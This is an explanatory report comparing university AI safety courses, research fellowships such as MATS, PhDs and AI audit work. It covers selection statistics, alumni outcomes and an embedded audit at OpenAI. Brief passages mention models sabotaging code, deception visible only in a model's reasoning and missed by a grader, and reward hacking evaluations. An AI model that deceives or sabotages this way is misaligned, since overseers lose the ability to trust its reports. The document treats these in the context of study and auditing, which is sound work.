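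Other employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a shorter trial reveals. Suppose an employer can watch either 10 people for three months or 45 people for four weeks, and will hire the best performer. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10 people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 45 about 2.2. The trial will sometimes pick the wrong person, so the expected ability of the person hired is

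*r* × *m*,

where *m* is 1.5 or 2.2 and *r* is the correlation between performance in the trial and true ability. The short trials win as long as their *r* is more than about 70% of the long trials' *r*. A university could arrange four-week placements between terms, but employers would have to supply the work and the supervisors, who are already scarce.

The easiest change for a university would be to have supervisors fill in structured evaluations instead of writing general letters. A supervisor would rate a student's research taste, speed, communication and independence, and give an example to support each rating. The university could also state how many of the supervisor's students received each rating, so that employers could see whether top marks were rare. Employers would still trust a supervisor they knew more than a stranger, at least until they had hired a few of the stranger's students.

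Several interviewees' complaints about coding suggest that trainees should also work in a large codebase with other people. They would submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. A university could keep one set of evaluation tools running from year to year and have each class fix and extend it. Students would have to understand code they didn't write, and graders could read the reviews as well as the finished work. The codebase would be much smaller than an AI company's, and someone would have to maintain it between terms.

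## How do fellowships compare with university courses?

Research fellowships offer much of what employers say applicants lack: months of full-time work on an open-ended problem, and a mentor who can later describe how the person handled it. They cost far more per person than a course and reject most applicants. Many alumni work in AI safety, but many already had research experience and a firm interest in the subject when they applied, so it is hard to tell how much the fellowship added.

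### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS runs its fellowships in Berkeley and London. Its *Summer 2026* page describes MATS's largest programme to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists the winter 2027 programme as 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 480 hours.

Each fellow joins a stream, a group built around one or more mentors and their research agenda. In the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some of the projects for about a week, submit their preferences, and begin an assigned project in week 2. Fellows have less choice in other streams. In one on defensive cybersecurity, the mentors set the direction and let the fellows choose the tactics.

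From then on, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks their progress and helps when they get stuck. Suppose a fellow is testing whether one AI model can catch another sabotaging code. The mentor might point out that the sabotage is too obvious for the result to mean much. The research manager would be more likely to notice that the fellow has lost three weeks to software problems and should ask another team for help.

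Fellows usually submit a research plan partway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS (2026) discourages applications from people who want a structured curriculum, an academic credential or tasks with well-defined answers.

MATS fellows in winter 2027 receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, plus housing, travel, office space and weekday lunches and dinners. They can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing for technical projects, or $8,000 for other projects, according to the programme's announcement.

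About 75% of MATS fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which MATS expects them to work largely independently. Applicants for the extension need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their earlier work blind. MATS accepts about 80% of applicants, so if both figures describe the same cohorts, nearly every fellow applies. The extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. So although MATS advertises a 12-week programme, an alumnus's achievements often reflect nine months or more of research.

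### Anthropic and Pivotal

The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months. Fellows choose an idea pitched by mentors at the company and shape it with them, aiming for a public result such as a paper. Anthropic gives fellows about $15,000 a month for computing. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, more than twice what MATS pays, although MATS also provides housing.

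Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program don't need a PhD or published papers, but they do need to program well in Python. The January 2027 tracks listed in USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems as well as safety and security, so future results from the programme may describe more than safety training.

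Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. Fellows meet an outside mentor and a Pivotal research manager every week, and typically write a paper or a policy brief. Strong projects can continue for up to six months, and Pivotal approved about 90% of extensions in a recent cohort. Fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal cautions that such scores are easy to game and don't measure the impact of the research.

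### A seminar and a fellowship side by side

The table compares Harvard's 2025 seminar with MATS. The Harvard hours combine 13 classes of 2.75 hours each with the 5.5 hours a week students reported spending on the course outside class.

| | Harvard CS 2881R (2025) | MATS (winter 2027, except selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 weekly classes | 12 weeks full-time, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
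| Hours | About 107 | 480 before any extension |
| Money | No stipend; up to about $550 per group for computing | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals; up to $16,000 a month for computing |
| Supervision | One professor and four teaching assistants for about 70 students | At least an hour a week with a mentor, plus a research manager |
| Selection | Entry task; 274 people expressed interest and about 70 took the course | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (summer 2026) |
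| Output | A replication, then a paper and poster, usually by a group | A research plan, then a project and a presentation |
| Credential | Credit towards a degree | No degree credit |

A fellow spends about four and a half times as many hours on the work as a Harvard student did, and the gap in supervision is even wider. At Harvard, the one compulsory meeting about the final project lasted 30 minutes for most groups, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, though students could also go to office hours. A MATS fellow gets at least 12 hours with a mentor over the programme.

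Fellowships are expensive. A technical fellow's stipend and maximum computing budget come to $67,200 over 12 weeks, before housing, travel and staff. Computing for Harvard's final projects cost at most about $165 per student, so the same $67,200 would cover computing for about 400 students. Neither figure includes teachers' time.

### How many people get in

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, according to an estimate from April 2026. That is around 30 times the enrolment of Harvard's seminar. The number of new researchers will be smaller, because some people do more than one fellowship and others leave the field.

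Fellowships often accept between 1% and 8% of applicants. Pivotal usually accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) gives 5% to 8% for MATS. Part-time, unpaid programmes are easier to get into. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that someone who applies to three to five SPAR projects has a 20% chance of getting into the programme.

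These rates depend heavily on which applicants the programme counts. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, a rate of 5.7%. Among the 804 who got far enough to apply to particular mentors, the rate was 16%. The rate also varied by subject. MATS made offers to 6.4% of the people who expressed an interest in empirical research and 2.2% of those interested in computing infrastructure.

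A low acceptance rate is weak evidence that the training is good. Both MATS and Pivotal shortened their application forms in 2026. If a shorter form doubles applications from 2,000 to 4,000 and the fellowship still has 120 places, the rate falls from 6% to 3% even though the fellowship hasn't changed. If most of the additional applicants are weak, a strong applicant's chances might barely change.

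Applying can also take a lot of time. The applicant who kept the winter 2026 log spent 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular streams and three on a work test, and did not get a place. That is longer than MIT's entire student-run introductory course, which takes 16 hours.

### Where fellows end up

MATS has published several versions of its main result. In its first call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A few months later, it gave the same figure for alumni who graduated before 2025. On its website, MATS now gives a figure of 75% for those who finished before 2026.

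The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that recent fellows are doing worse, since they have had less time to find a job. None of these announcements explains how MATS traced its alumni or decided which jobs counted. A security engineer at an AI company, for example, might or might not count as working in AI safety.

For its 2024 alumni survey, MATS contacted people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. The survey is therefore consistent with the current claim of 75%, but also with a much lower share.

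The 78% also combines two different groups. About 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which aims to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. The other 29% were doing independent research. For some people that means a productive year on a grant, and for others it may be a way to keep working between job applications. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. The share of all alumni with a job or internship in alignment or control could be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

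Publication figures also cover a wide range of work. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Nobody has to review a forum post before it appears, though a good one can be more useful than a weak conference paper.

Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. The hiring figure is more reliable than a survey result in one respect, because Anthropic knows whom it has hired. But the company also chose the fellows and watched them work for four months before deciding whether to employ them, so the programme is partly a way of assessing job candidates.

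The papers are good evidence that fellows can carry out a project, but weaker evidence that they can choose a good one, because a mentor usually proposed the idea. The University of Chicago's description of the programme gives a higher publication figure, with over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort producing papers. Anthropic may have singled out a strong cohort, or more recent fellows may still be writing their papers.

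### What alumni think helped them

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered another survey, which included a question about how the fellowship had helped them. MATS counted these answers:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
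| Other | 6 |

In its summary, MATS states that connections and stronger résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. But skills had the most mentions, though only just more than résumés. The summary makes more sense if MATS grouped résumés, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions to 32 for skills. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, however, so the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. Skills were also ahead in the 2024 survey. Asked how MATS had helped in job applications, 49% of alumni named research or technical skills and 38% named achievements that employers could easily recognise.

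The employer figures from the 2025 survey look unreliable. They list all 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at leading AI companies, and 94% of the same people as working at AI safety organisations. According to the summary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at safety organisations, yet no cohort in the detailed figures falls below 83%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, or the categories must overlap in a way that MATS doesn't explain. MATS also warns that the respondents were its more engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

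### Better teaching or better selection

There is a strong case that MATS fellows' career outcomes partly reflect who is admitted. MATS's ideal applicant already knows as much about AI safety as someone who has finished a BlueDot course, has done research at roughly postgraduate level, and strongly wants a career in the field. MATS also admits people who fall short of this description, but many fellows would probably have found related work without the program.

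In a review of its admissions, MATS (2026) found that application information explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so these figures don't show how much selection matters across all applicants. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, even though being tall helped nearly all of them turn professional. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, including one in which MATS changed its review process. MATS concluded that who applies matters more to quality than how it scores the applications.

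Some evidence suggests that fellows learn a lot as well. In 2024, 78% of respondents said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those answers cover a wide range of confidence, and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit. Still, fellows probably learn something from 480 hours of supervised research.

Fellows also give up other ways of learning. One former machine-learning engineer thought that staying in their old job might have made them a better engineer, because its technical problems were harder. Another respondent would have spent more time learning to code. A third found that leaving for an unrelated project had slightly strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Many fellows would have done something useful otherwise, so the benefit of a fellowship is only what it adds beyond that.

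A fellowship can help someone get a job without teaching them anything, because a mentor can vouch in a reference for skills the person already had. This benefits the fellow and an employer who would otherwise have overlooked them, but it only changes who gets the job.

### What a fair comparison would need

MATS could measure its effect by drawing lots among applicants near the cutoff. For summer 2026, its mentors ranked 189 applicants they might take, and MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted the other 63. Suppose it had made offers to the 66 highest-ranked applicants and drawn lots among the remaining 123 for the other 60 offers. If 70% of the winners and 50% of the losers worked in AI safety two years later, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, plus or minus about 17.

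That would be too imprecise to settle much, but MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, and pooling three lotteries of this size would reduce the margin of error to about 10 points. Mentors might object, since many want a person with particular skills for a particular project. Applicants who lose the lottery might also join fellowships at Pivotal or Anthropic. The lottery would then compare MATS with other fellowships and underestimate what fellowships achieve as a group.

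Fellowships and university courses are hard to compare because their students start with different levels of experience. A seminar that takes a newcomer through a first replication may teach more than a fellowship that helps an experienced researcher finish another paper, but the experienced researcher is far more likely to be working in the field a year later. A fair study would give both groups the same tasks at the start and end, with graders who didn't know which programme each person had attended. It would then follow everyone, including dropouts, for the same length of time and use one definition of AI safety work for both groups.

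The study would also have to account for cost. Suppose a fellowship costs $100,000 per person, including staff, and one fellow in five enters AI safety who otherwise would not have. Each additional worker then costs $500,000. A course that costs $3,000 per student would match that figure if three in every 500 students entered the field because of it. No existing survey could detect an effect that small, so a course could be a much better or much worse investment than a fellowship without anybody knowing. The calculation treats all additional workers as equally useful, but a fellowship might produce people who can contribute sooner.

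### What courses can do that fellowships don't

A student can take a course before deciding on a career. When Harvard asked students why they had enrolled, 22 ticked "elective" and 14 ticked a degree requirement. A winter fellowship at MATS takes 40 hours a week in the middle of the academic year, which is a lot for someone who is only curious. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments do 20 hours a week, and its summer programme fits most university holidays better.

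Courses can also serve students who remain unconvinced about the risks of AI. One student in Harvard's official evaluation was not especially worried about those risks and did not plan to switch to safety research, but valued the "very high quality introduction" and recommended the course. A fellowship meant to supply the field with researchers might reasonably consider that place wasted, but a university need not, because the student may go on to build AI systems and will know what to test for.

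Fellowships have less reason than university courses to admit dissenters. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants whose scores were in the top fifth as people they might take, compared with only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications.

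The score may partly measure knowledge, since people who have studied AI safety know which answers are expected and may also be better prepared for research. But an able applicant who has thought hard about the risks and disagrees with the list would also get a low score. MATS recommends keeping the question, which it regards as an effective screen that takes few resources. Stanford's governance course, by contrast, assigns opposing forecasts of AI's future on the first day, and a student can do well while defending either. However, university teaching doesn't guarantee open debate, and some Harvard students complained about the lack of it.

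A university could cheaply copy some of what fellows value. In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni rated their peers as either a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Mentors with little time or experience were generally the least useful. A university short of safety researchers could still give students a shared workspace and a term-long project, and have them present results to each other every week.

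Courses can also prepare people for fellowships, and fellows sometimes bring the subject back to their universities. One MATS alumnus reported getting more people at their university interested in alignment research, and their adviser was going to teach a safety course the following semester.

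## Does coursework prepare graduates for research?

Coursework gives students practice in most steps of a small research project, but little practice in choosing a question and working on it for months. It is hard to tell whether this is enough to start a research career. The most detailed data come from a 2026 analysis of applications to MATS, in which applicants with several kinds of earlier AI safety involvement did only slightly better than those with few. Some students have turned coursework into published research, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

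### The steps of a research project

| Step | Typical coursework | What students rarely practise |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Picking a paper from a list, or extending a known result | Dropping a weak question after weeks of work |
| Read | Set papers, reviews and debates | Finding the important papers unaided |
| Design | A small change to a published experiment | Inventing a measure where none exists |
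| Code | A short program, often adapted from public code | Working in code that many people share |
| Run | Cheap experiments on small models | Long or expensive runs |
| Interpret | Comparing a result with a published figure | Making sense of a result with nothing to compare it to |
| Write | A short paper or poster | Revising a paper for outside reviewers |

Courses probably cover reading better than any other step of research. In one seminar at Princeton University, students debate papers twice a week, and the debates make up 35% of the grade.

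The other steps need more time than most courses have. Harvard's students had about four weeks for their final projects in 2025, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The compulsory proposal and meeting came about two weeks in, leaving roughly two weeks for the experiments and the paper. A group whose first idea failed at that point had little time to start again, so students had good reason to pick a question likely to give a clear answer. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak wrote that weekly homework was hard to fit into such a broad course, and worried that students learn less without enough hands-on experience.

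### How MATS chooses its fellows

In May 2026, MATS analysed applications from five cohorts. Its overview is unsigned and exploratory, and it covers 31 analyses with no overall correction for multiple comparisons, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. Its summaries sometimes conflict with its tables, which are more reliable. For example, the summary lists about 600 people at the final stage of selection for summer 2026, but the table lists 804.

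MATS selected applicants in three stages. First, a language model screened 2,203 applications, and MATS removed 212 that clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applicants against rubrics, and about 60% did not advance. The other 804 applied to particular mentors. According to MATS, mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189 they might take, and 126 received offers.

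For applicants interested in empirical research, the second-stage score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physics student who scored 80 out of 100 for research skills in a distant field would have that score cut to 48, which would lower the student's overall score by 16 points. If the graders judged the student's experience to be adjacent because of a replication done for a safety course, the student would regain 10 of those points. A course might therefore help someone who can already do research more than someone who can't.

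### What predicted selection

MATS uses a statistic called AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a piece of information predicts selection. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't, counting a tie as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. For example, if two ranked applicants score 3 and 1 and three unranked applicants score 2, 1 and 0, the ranked applicant scores higher in four of the six possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

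MATS asked applicants which kinds of AI safety involvement they had, such as a structured course or a research programme. It reports that the number of kinds had an AUC of 0.525 (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.547), barely better than chance. Years of involvement did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants whose answers MATS could use. The second-stage score had an AUC of 0.82, but this is partly circular because applicants with low scores never reached the mentors. Among applicants who did reach them, the AUC was 0.68.

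The 0.525 figure is weak evidence about courses. A weekend course and a year in a research programme each count as one kind of involvement, so the count measures variety rather than depth. MATS also can't easily separate courses from research programmes, because a fault in the application form showed many applicants who ticked "structured course" the follow-up questions about research programmes, and vice versa.

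A useful course could look harmful in data like these if most of the people who take it are beginners. Suppose a course raises beginners' chance of being ranked by a mentor from 2% to 4%, and experienced researchers' chance from 10% to 12%. If 500 of 1,000 beginners take the course but only 100 of 1,000 experienced researchers do, mentors will rank 5.3% of those who took it and 7.1% of those who didn't.

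However, the low figure is consistent with MATS's stated criteria. MATS describes earlier AI safety experience as "helpful but not required" and looks mainly for motivation and evidence of ability. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a past applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience.

### Who vouches for an applicant

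An applicant's choice of referee was more informative. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* For referees who were academics in AI or machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%.

Both comparisons include 412 applicants with no classified referee, and mentors ranked only three of them. Many had dropped out before completing a full application. Without those 412, the gap for AI safety referees is still large (19.6% against 8.9%), but the gap for academic referees shrinks to 11.3% against 9.7%, which could easily be chance.

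This is discouraging for students whose only referee is their course professor. But a referee at an AI safety organisation has usually worked with the applicant, so the 19.6% reflects the applicant's experience and motivation as well as the reference. A student would probably gain more from a term's project under a safety researcher than from asking a visiting speaker for a letter.

### Selection and later performance

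The research programme MATS used the same coding test in three cohorts, and its scores predicted who got in, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, so even the strongest explains only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

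Coding may still matter for research. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, most of whom could already program well. Each cohort also had only 57 to 71 fellows, too few to detect a small effect. Still, the result suggests that a student who already programs as well as a typical fellow should spend spare time on something else.

Application features explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but some of that was probably chance. If a regression on *n* people uses *p* features that predict nothing, it will still appear to explain *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation on average. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* seems to use about five features for the earliest cohort, which had 57 fellows. Chance alone would explain about 9% of the variation in that cohort, slightly more than the 8% MATS found. For the later cohorts, which had about nine features, chance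 would explain 14% to 17%. MATS found 34% and 26%, so those applications probably contained some useful information.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only 86 fellows, from the one cohort with data on both referees and performance. Mentors gave fellows with an academic AI referee an average rating of 7.18 out of 10, against 7.67 for the others. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest, but knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions based on application reviewers' scores.

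The ratings are a rough measure of research ability. Mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but a single factor explains 60% to 70% of the variation in the four scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's work overall may be giving that fellow higher scores in all four areas.

### Student work that became research

The best case for coursework is that some of it has produced publishable research. A University of Amsterdam course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI has an unusually good publication record. Students reproduce a published algorithm in groups and write a report. Staff encouraged them to submit their work to a reproducibility challenge, and the ReScience journal accepted nine reports (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021, *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness,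 Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency*). Students from the course wrote 21 of the 43 papers accepted in the following year's challenge (*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, 2022).

That is nearly half of the accepted papers from one course. But coding agents have made a successful replication much weaker evidence of ability since these students did their work.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a preprint written mainly by Harvard undergraduates, goes well beyond replicating Anthropic's finding about concepts inserted into a model's internal state. It uses the same small model as the Harvard course project on that finding, so the paper probably grew out of the project.

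In their first test, the students asked the model whether it had detected an inserted thought, and it appeared to be right up to 97% of the time. They then inserted concepts in the same way but asked other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's answers shifted towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount. The insertion had made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so the 97% result was not evidence that it could examine its own state.

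The students next designed a test that the model couldn't pass just by tending to answer "yes". The model was given ten sentences and had to pick the one where the students had inserted a concept. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, but only when they inserted the concept early in the model's processing. The paper doesn't overturn the original finding, because Hahami and colleagues studied one small model and Anthropic had run similar control questions on its own larger models.

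The head teaching assistant at Harvard sees this kind of checking as a role for universities in general. Many safety papers report that a method worked, and academics can find out when it stops working. Students can do this with few resources, and they have less reason than the original researchers to hope the result holds up.

Publishing such work may also help students get into research. MATS's reviewers scored each applicant's publication record, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* identifies that score as the clearest signal to keep. The score was associated with both mentors' ratings and later publications. But MATS tested its predictions of later publications on the same people it had used to build them, so the predictions look more accurate than they would be for new applicants. People who have published before may also just be more likely to publish again.

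### The PhD route

A PhD offers much more research practice than any course. At 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, a four-year PhD comes to about 7,400 hours, compared with about 107 for Harvard's seminar and 480 for a MATS fellowship without its extension. That leaves time to drop a question, start another and still finish a thesis. Doctoral students also have to choose questions repeatedly, the step that students practise least in courses.

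A course can help someone get into a PhD program by giving them a finished project and a professor who can describe how they worked on it. Academic references may count for more in PhD admissions than at MATS, because academics make the decisions. But nobody seems to have compared people who went from a safety course into a PhD with similar people who took no such course.

There isn't a clear comparison between PhD training and other routes into safety research either. People at doctoral level made up 20% to 28% of applicants in four earlier MATS cohorts, so many evidently thought a fellowship would add something. They might have lacked knowledge of AI safety, contacts in the field or a job.

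The share then appears to fall to 8% in 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* But the four education levels for that year add up to only 75%, compared with 98% or more in the other cohorts. If the missing quarter of applicants were mostly at doctoral level, the share may not have fallen. The figures are therefore poor evidence that people with PhDs are losing interest in the field.

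The main drawback of a PhD is how long it takes. A student who starts in 2026 might finish in 2030, and by then AI may do much of the work the student trained for. A broad scientific training might stay useful longer than expertise in one current method, but nobody can test that yet.

### What is left for junior researchers

The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that AI was raising the standard a person must meet to contribute. David Demitri Africa goes further, arguing that as experiments become easier to carry out, senior researchers with good judgement become more valuable, and that the field should stop funding people whose main role is implementation. If Africa is right, a course that mainly teaches students to run other people's experiments is training them for work that is disappearing.

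Recent evidence suggests that skill at designing experiments won't keep graduates ahead of AI either. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. If the best expert needed 40 hours on a single chip to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would typically have needed about 17 hours.

The 24 experts had research experience related to their problems and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand, but the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A graduate with one safety course would presumably have done worse. An attempt cost an average of $9,123 for an expert, including salary, and $282 for Opus 5.5.

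The best models' efficiency at reaching a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months on a separate measure.

TasteVal's problems came with clear scores, but Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems. The models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. Much safety research is like the version with hidden scoring, because there is no agreed score for whether a model is honest.

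None of the 540 final submissions Jaffe and Sherburn labelled contained a genuinely new idea. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. Most submissions combined known methods.

The models also had a weakness that a course could teach students to avoid. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Suppose a model's test score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a student runs the old and new methods once each, a new method that has no effect will still beat the old one by 1.5 points or more about 30% of the time. If the student averages ten runs of each, that happens about 5% of the time.

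Researchers also seem better than AI at judging which safety projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models agreed with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Newer models may do better.

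Even experienced researchers found these judgements hard. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then talked through their differences in pairs, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Agreement among those was 68%. Some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, while others were about how well a method would work.

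A course could use the same exercise. Students would score several proposals alone, explain their scores to a partner and then revise them. The class could run the smallest two or three experiments to see whose predictions held up. Students would get practice choosing questions without devoting a whole term to one project, although a small experiment can't show whether an ambitious one would have succeeded.

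The field also has a reason to keep training juniors even if AI can do most of their current work. Senior researchers are already scarce, and most of them developed their judgement by doing the kind of work that AI is taking over. An organisation that stopped hiring juniors would save supervision time now but have fewer people to promote later, though this would matter less if AI also learned to choose research questions.

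## Does coursework prepare graduates for audit work?

Technical safety courses prepare students to design tests of a model and interpret the results, which is one part of AI audit work. They give much less practice in dealing with a client who controls the evidence and may dispute the findings. No standard qualification fills this gap yet, and audit firms mostly train their own staff.

### Three jobs called AI audit

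"AI audit" can mean testing a model, checking how a company manages its AI, or assessing whether the company obeys the law. A technical auditor measures what a system does. For example, the British Standards Institution tests algorithms, models and datasets to check that a system performs as intended, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

A management-system auditor compares a company's policies, roles and routines with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Suppose a hospital's policy requires staff to review every AI tool once a year. The auditor might pick 20 tools at random, ask for each one's latest review, and find that three are missing. This check takes no programming, but the auditor has to judge whether the missing reviews are oversights or a sign that the routine has broken down.

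Before calculating anything, a compliance auditor has to work out whether the law covers the tool being audited. According to *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), laws such as New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act have encouraged companies to seek assurance. Assurance is a broad term for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and reporting the result.

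| | Testing a model | Checking a management system | Assessing legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | How often does the model fail? | Does the company follow its own routines? | Has the company met its legal duties? |
| Criteria | A developer's claim or a limit on failures | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A statute and its regulations |
| Main evidence | Test results and transcripts | Policies, records and interviews | Legal documents, records and sometimes test results |
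| Closest coursework | Technical safety | AI governance | AI law |

A company can pass one kind of audit and fail another. For example, a bank might keep perfect records of how its staff approved a chatbot, but the chatbot might still give customers bad advice. The three kinds of audit work also suit different graduates, so it helps applicants to ask which one an employer means.

### One engagement, step by step

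Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies and outside evaluators usually keep the terms of their agreements private. One exception is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce agreed to send staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December.

Transluce and OpenAI first agreed on a scope. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, so it is mainly assessing OpenAI's tests rather than its models. A narrow scope makes a six-week job manageable, but a company could also use one to steer auditors away from its worst problems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they learn more.

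An auditor also needs criteria, which are often unsettled for AI systems. One option, from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. If a company claims that its monitoring catches 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage, the auditor can test that number. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the questions, metrics and pass marks before anyone sees the results, so that the auditor can't adjust them afterwards.

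Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw reasoning the models write before answering. They can also review selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and OpenAI's written case that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI can refuse, and it must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

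Critics think this access is too limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

Transluce has not yet reported any findings, but an invented example shows how an auditor could reach one. Suppose a company's evaluation labels 100 of 10,000 transcripts deceptive, and the company reports a deception rate of 1%. An auditor reads 200 of the other 9,900, chosen at random, and finds that the model lied in 12 of them (6%). If that rate holds for all 9,900, the company missed about 594 cases, and the true deception rate is about 7%. Because the auditor read only 200 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 10%.

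The auditor then looks for the cause and finds that the company's automatic grader was given only the model's final answers, while the lies were apparent only from its reasoning. This completes the four parts of an audit finding. The criterion is the claimed rate of 1%, the condition is a rate of about 7%, the cause is the grader's lack of access to the reasoning, and the effect is that managers released a model based on a wrong number.

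The company should get a chance to correct mistakes before the auditor finalises the report. It might point out that the user had asked for fiction in four of the 12 transcripts. Removing those would lower the estimate to about 5%, which would still contradict the company's claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record such objections and how they dealt with them.

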